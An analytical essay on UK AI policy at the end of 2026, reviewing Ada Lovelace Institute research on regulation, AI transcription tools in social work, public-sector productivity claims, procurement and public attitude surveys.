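The main objection, made in the white paper, is that the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A developer in California cannot foresee how a Leeds supermarket will configure its screening software. The last of Parker's three questions about AI systems, whether a system works in context, supports this objection because no test before release can fully answer it. Heavy duties might also entrench the largest companies, which can afford to comply. And developers can do little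 to correct a model once they have released it for anyone to download.

Upstream rules can still be justified, but they are not enough on their own. It would be reasonable to require developers to test for known dangers, share what they find and report incidents, while the supermarket remained responsible for checking whom its software turns away. Parker does not say in her column how she would divide these duties, which models she has in mind or who would decide that a product is safe. The Nuffield report goes further on platforms, proposing to make safety standards a condition of operating in the UK and to ban existing companies that fail to meet them.

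### The law at the end of 2026

The UK still has no general AI law. Data protection, equality and online safety law apply to some uses of AI, as do the rules for sectors such as medicine and finance. Labour, which came to power in 2024, had promised legislation on the most powerful models. In his 2025 evidence, Birtwistle said that the consultation had been delayed and that officials had described the bill as dealing with "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a law would not help job applicants rejected by AI systems already in use.

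In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came close to Ada's position. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called the existing law "patchy and confused" and complained that developers could pass liability to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator, and bans on the most dangerous uses. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The resemblance to Ada's proposals does not prove that Ada influenced the committee, since it held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

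The Joint Committee on Human Rights' approach is also more complete than one aimed only at developers, because it covers particular uses of AI too. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose.

The government's two-month deadline to reply passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Four days later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion about frontier AI. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the AI Security Institute still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Nobody had a statutory power to get access to a model, developers had no general duty to report incidents, and the government lacked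 powers to halt a deployment. Given these gaps, and a voluntary stage that has now lasted more than three years, Ada's 2023 request for mandatory reporting looks sensible.

Ministers seem divided. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government that could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

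Reynolds has a point, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. A developer might decide that complying with a separate British regime was not worth the trouble. But the EU already has special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and Birtwistle told the human rights committee that almost all the major AI companies had signed up to them. A British law that required the same documents and incident reports would add little to those companies' costs. Reynolds's warning applies more strongly to a separate British safety test before release, which is one way to read Parker's demand that products be safe before use.

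## AI in public services and what the public expects of it

Whether an AI tool will help a council's social workers depends on how staff use it, so the council cannot find out from a developer's safety test. Two weeks after Labour took office, Parker and Matt Davies published a post on Ada's website, *AI in the public sector* (2024), in which they asked whether a system works, whether it works well enough for everyone, and whether it works in context.

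They doubted that anyone in government could answer these questions for the tools already in use. In a National Audit Office survey the year before, 37% of public bodies were using AI and about as many were piloting or planning it. Nobody kept a full list of the systems or a record of which ones worked.

### AI note-taking in social work

AI transcription tools record a conversation and use a foundation model to turn the recording into a transcript, a summary or a draft case note. According to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, 85 UK councils use one such product, Magic Notes. Social workers have good reason to want such a tool because they spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support, as Parker reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026).

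Her column presents a study by colleagues at Ada, including Lara Groves and Oliver Bruff. They interviewed people in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that wrote about the study. Bruff described the design in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team did 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and also spoke to managers who buy and evaluate them and to outside experts. Interviews like these are good at revealing what kinds of benefit and error occur, but not how often. People who kept using the tools after trying them may also be keener on them than their colleagues.

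Almost all the social workers reported benefits from the tools. Some had halved the time they spent writing documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years, and many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type. But the tools also produced false information. One draft record described suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker caught the error before it reached the council's system. Another draft focused on irrelevant details when the social worker needed it to cover the parents' arguments at home.

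Parker accepts that a carefully used tool might still produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. That is the right comparison, but these interviews could not provide the evidence for it.

There is more reason to doubt that the tools work well enough for everyone. Bruff cited academic evidence that they can perform worse for people with speech impediments, some accents or a first language other than English. Some social workers would not record people with paranoia, and some children associated recording with police interviews. Parker adds the example of a slight gender bias in summaries. A social worker reading one note at a time would probably never notice it, because it would only show up across hundreds of notes.

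The study found that councils make social workers responsible for correcting the drafts, but nobody has settled what a proper check involves. Some social workers skimmed a note for two minutes and pasted it into the system. Others checked it line by line, sometimes for hours, and saved no time. Nobody admitted to leaving errors in their own records, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records, so some of them must be overestimating how well they check.

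Parker also worries about who will get the time saved. In February 2026 she wrote that most social workers could decide how to use it, though "one team leader" thought managers might later demand larger caseloads. *Measuring up*, published in May 2026, refers instead to "some managers". The study therefore offers little evidence for this concern, but there is some outside support. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same CELCIS webinar that some other areas had used the time to give social workers more cases. He had refused to do this because his staff were already working nine unpaid hours a week.

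### Does saved time make a service more productive?

Parker's May 2026 column draws on a briefing by her colleagues Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies, who reviewed the evidence. Productivity is the ratio of outputs to inputs. In her example, a company that spends £100 million making umbrellas and sells them for £200 million has a ratio of two. If it spent £50 million and earned the same revenue, the ratio would be four.

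Public services are harder to measure because most have no sale price. One shortcut is to value a service at what it costs, so £30 billion spent on schools counts as £30 billion of education, and the ratio of output to cost is always one, however good or bad the teaching is. The Office for National Statistics instead counts what a service delivers, such as knee operations, and takes account of quality, such as how well patients recover. Even this covers only part of what Parker calls public value, which is what a service achieves for people, including its quality and fairness.

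If a council uses AI transcription to assign each social worker two more families, its measured output rises, but it may fall later if visits get worse or exhausted staff resign.

Parker notes that the government's 2025 plans to invest in digital technology and AI drew on its estimates of savings and productivity gains, which run as high as £45 billion a year. Civil Service World's *AI could transform Whitehall* gives other estimates of £4.8 billion to £40 billion. Departments are under pressure to find savings because the 2025 Spending Review calls for £14 billion of annual efficiency gains by 2028–29, according to Global Government Forum's *Making AI Transformation Happen in Government* (2025).

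Parker finds several faults in the existing studies. Many measure time or money saved but not whether the service improved. Few include the lifetime cost of the technology. Some rely on people's estimates of how much time AI saved them, with no option to say that a task took longer, so the result can't be negative. Others use an AI model to judge which parts of a job AI could do, often without consulting anyone who does that job. Published summaries tend to give one encouraging figure instead of the full range, and AI companies fund or shape much of the research. Hardly anyone checks what happened after a pilot ends.

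An invented example shows how much the costs matter. Suppose a social worker has ten meetings a week, and a transcription tool saves her 40 minutes of typing after each. The council pays £40 a week for her licence, training and technical support. Her time costs £30 an hour, so that bill equals the cost of 80 minutes of her work.

| Invented figures, in minutes a week | 20 minutes of checking per meeting | 35 minutes of checking per meeting |
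|---|---|---|
| Typing saved | 400 | 400 |
| Checking | −200 | −350 |
| Running costs, as working time | −80 | −80 |
| Net saving | 120 | −30 |

The council could accurately report that the tool saves almost seven hours of typing, but the net saving depends on how long the employee spends checking each note. The council gains two hours if she takes 20 minutes per note and loses half an hour if she takes 35. It breaks even at 32 minutes, well within the range of checking times that Ada's researchers heard about. Even if the tool lost a little time, it could still be worth buying if it made the records more accurate or kept her from quitting, which is why Parker wants evaluators to measure errors, service quality and staff wellbeing too.

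She also advises researchers to publish ranges, compare people's own estimates with observed working time, and expect the same tool to save time in one office and waste it in another. This is sensible, but she deliberately doesn't single out any study, so readers can't tell how far correcting the faults would lower the £45 billion figure.

### The case for moving quickly

Ministers have a serious argument for adopting AI quickly. As prime minister, Keir Starmer set the rule that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality", as quoted by Bruff in The MJ. While officials wait for better studies, social workers keep typing in the evenings and patients wait for scan results. Also, much of the evidence Parker wants can come only from services that use the tools.

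The government's AI Exemplars programme put this into practice with pilots across departments. In *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported that AI tools had summarised more than 150,000 probation meetings, and that a fund for diagnostic AI had supported millions of scans and helped to shorten turnaround times. The probation figure is evidence that staff use the tool, but not that they supervise people any better.

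GDS also ran a trial of AI coding assistants in more than 50 public sector organisations. Developers saved an average of 56 minutes per working day, but organisations assigned only 1,900 of the 2,500 licences, according to the technology company Version 1. If the government paid for every licence, the average saving per licence was at most about 43 minutes a day, which would still be a large gain at roughly a tenth of a working day. Programming is an unusually favourable case, though, because developers can run code to see whether it works, and social workers can't test case notes that way.

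Council trials are smaller. Somerset Council gave Magic Notes to 20 children's services staff, and practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week. The pilot team in Dumfries and Galloway saved up to nine hours. Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute studied 91 staff in three English councils in 2024 and interviewed 11 of them. Staff thought the tool improved their direct work with people, but some corrections took a long time. These trials make it very likely that many social workers save time, but they are much weaker evidence of how much, since volunteers and struggling teams may gain more than most. They provide almost no evidence about the people receiving care.

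GDS concluded that pilots were slow to scale up, partly because teams struggled to show value early and departments repeated each other's work. So the lack of evidence that Parker criticises also delays adoption.

### What automation can remove from policymaking

Parker had raised similar doubts about Whitehall's own work in *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, an essay she wrote for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, after the 2024 change of government. She considered separately whether AI would make policy better and whether it would make policymaking quicker, and found little evidence for either. Better analysis also needs better data. When researchers used NHS records to study the risks of COVID-19, more than a quarter of GP records lacked the patient's ethnicity.

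Parker's best example is the public consultation. The government's Incubator for AI was piloting a tool called Consult to sort the responses, and claimed that automation could save most of the £80 million spent on analysing them. Parker accepted that it would save thousands of hours, but warned that an official who never reads the responses might miss the one story that would change a policy. People might also write less, or not respond at all, if they expected only a machine to read their answers.

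Parker admits that the existing process is often a mechanical coding exercise, which weakens the objection. A tired official who has already read hundreds of responses doesn't read closely either. Officials could let the software sort every response and still read a few hundred themselves, including those that were hardest for it to classify. This would keep most of the saving and most of what she values.

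### Buying AI, disclosing it and testing it

Public bodies often buy AI with little information beyond what the seller tells them. In their 2024 post, Parker and Davies proposed stricter conditions for suppliers, so that buyers could demand information about a system and the data behind it. They also wanted more technical skill inside the public sector and, in the longer term, an independent advice service for buyers. Parker wrote about procurement again in a December 2024 column for Global Government Forum. In their study, Groves and Bruff add that councils should state what outcome they expect before they buy a transcription tool, because otherwise a council that wanted better care may judge the tool on hours saved.

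A single council has little power to make a large AI developer disclose anything, so these conditions would work much better if the whole public sector adopted them together.

Parker and Davies also wanted the government to enforce the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. Teams would have to add a tool when its pilot began and update the entry when they changed or retired it. The transcription study recommended that councils record their note-taking tools there too, which would help a judge or a family find out that AI may have drafted a care record. mySociety's *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?* (2026) reported that in July 2026 it was still hard to find out which AI systems public bodies use and how they affect people. Even a complete register would not show whether the tools work.

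In *Do we need a ‘What Works Centre’ for public sector AI?* (2025), Parker proposes creating one. What Works Centres gather and publish evidence on policy in fields such as education and crime prevention. The oldest, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), is very influential in the health service. Parker wants the new centre to begin with a problem, such as slow benefits assessments, and compare AI with other ways of solving it. It would also keep a library of cases so that departments could learn from each other's failures. The Commons Public Accounts Committee had found "no systematic mechanism" for sharing lessons from the government's pilots.

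The comparison with NICE makes the proposal look slightly stronger than it is. NICE can draw on hundreds of thousands of studies, while a centre for AI would start with only a few, and suppliers might replace a model before the centre had finished testing it. The centre would also need backing inside government. The Institute for Government sees a strong case for government setting up and supporting independent evidence centres, and adds that senior sponsors can help to secure institutional support for them. NICE has also had to work out how to adopt AI for its internal processes, and did so with Ada in a report that Latest Health News' *Care and consideration* (2026) summarises.

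The centre could deal with the problem of speed by answering the three questions separately. It could run the same few hundred recordings, with a wide range of accents, through every transcription tool and repeat the test whenever a supplier changed its model. That would largely cover accuracy and fairness within days. Fieldwork on how social workers use the notes would take months, but its findings would stay useful for longer because offices change more slowly than software.

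### Why public acceptance matters

An official once asked Parker whether the public cared enough about AI policy for any of this to matter. She replied in *Why public legitimacy for AI in the public sector* (2025). She argues from principle that people cannot choose a different justice system or welfare state, so the ones they have must use technology in ways they accept.

She also argues that losing the confidence of the public or staff has practical consequences. Three million people opted out of sharing their health data after a backlash against a plan to collect GP records in England. When students protested against the algorithm that graded their A-levels in 2020, other AI projects in education stopped too. Staff can also lose confidence. Social workers using a tool that predicted which families might need help did not know what to say when they rang a family to whom nothing had happened.

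These cases show that a loss of trust can be damaging, but not that it is common, since many uses of data attract no attention. An official who cared only about avoiding a backlash might keep quiet about a new system, so the argument has to rest more on principle than Parker's emphasis on consequences suggests.

### What the surveys found

Much of her evidence on public opinion comes from a nationally representative survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. For the second wave, published in March 2025, they questioned about 3,500 UK residents. Concern about using AI to assess welfare claims had risen from 44% to 59% in two years, according to The MJ. In *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, Ada reported that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, against 39% of the general population. People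 on lower incomes saw less benefit in every use of AI in the survey.

On regulation, 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. In *License to build* (2025), Parker presents this as an increase from 62% in 2023. Both figures show majority support for regulation, but they come from different questions, so they cannot show that support grew. The 62% favoured laws that would ban some uses of AI and guide the rest. A person might support such laws and still feel uneasy about AI, or feel reassured by much weaker ones.

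*License to build* introduces Ada's June 2025 briefing on attitudes to AI in the public sector, which combines four surveys of about 16,000 people with in-depth research involving about 400. People judged each use of AI separately rather than holding one opinion about it. They worried that officials would rely too much on technology and that it would create a "two-tier society". They also valued an explanation from a human more than extra accuracy. Survey respondents consider that trade-off in the abstract, so the preference may be weaker when lower accuracy could mean a later cancer diagnosis.

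Parker's July 2025 column, *Troubling or trusted*, is about the big tech companies behind the tools. In Ada's national survey, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing data with private companies, and only 3% were not concerned at all. Public suspicion of a company's motives doesn't prove that its product is bad value. The government had just announced partnerships with Google and OpenAI. Parker warned that such deals could make public services dependent on a few suppliers, and she asked ministers to explain how companies influence the adoption of their own products. Dependence is a problem because a council that has trained its staff on one system will find it hard to leave when the price rises.

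Support for regulation seems strong across surveys. In Ada's December 2025 polling, 89% of respondents wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Parker argued in her column that month, *Great (public) expectations* (2025), that AI should be "safe before sale".

A good survey can show how widespread a worry is and who feels it most, but not whether a regulator would prevent the harm. Nor can it show how much people would give up to have a new regulator, since respondents can agree to one without giving up anything. Their answers can also change as they learn more. The innovation charity Nesta found that 41% of the public thought AI in the public sector "dangerous or unproven", while 29% thought it transformative. But Peach reports in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* that when people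 learned more about particular tools, their fears often turned into practical criticisms. Ada's citizens' juries and councils allow for this kind of learning, but they involve far fewer people.

For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman, Salter and two co-authors (2026) ran a survey experiment with carers in England. Each carer read one of three versions of a social care assessment, assigned at random. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third also used an AI summary but didn't mention a check, and carers rated it much less fair. With a check, the AI tool scored about as well overall as handwritten notes. It did better on transparency but worse on privacy and on whether the person felt like more than a case.

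The carers judged an imaginary assessment, but random assignment makes it fairly clear that the check caused the difference. The scenario did not specify how thorough the check was, so a council could satisfy the carers with a two-minute skim that misses an invented report of suicidal thoughts.
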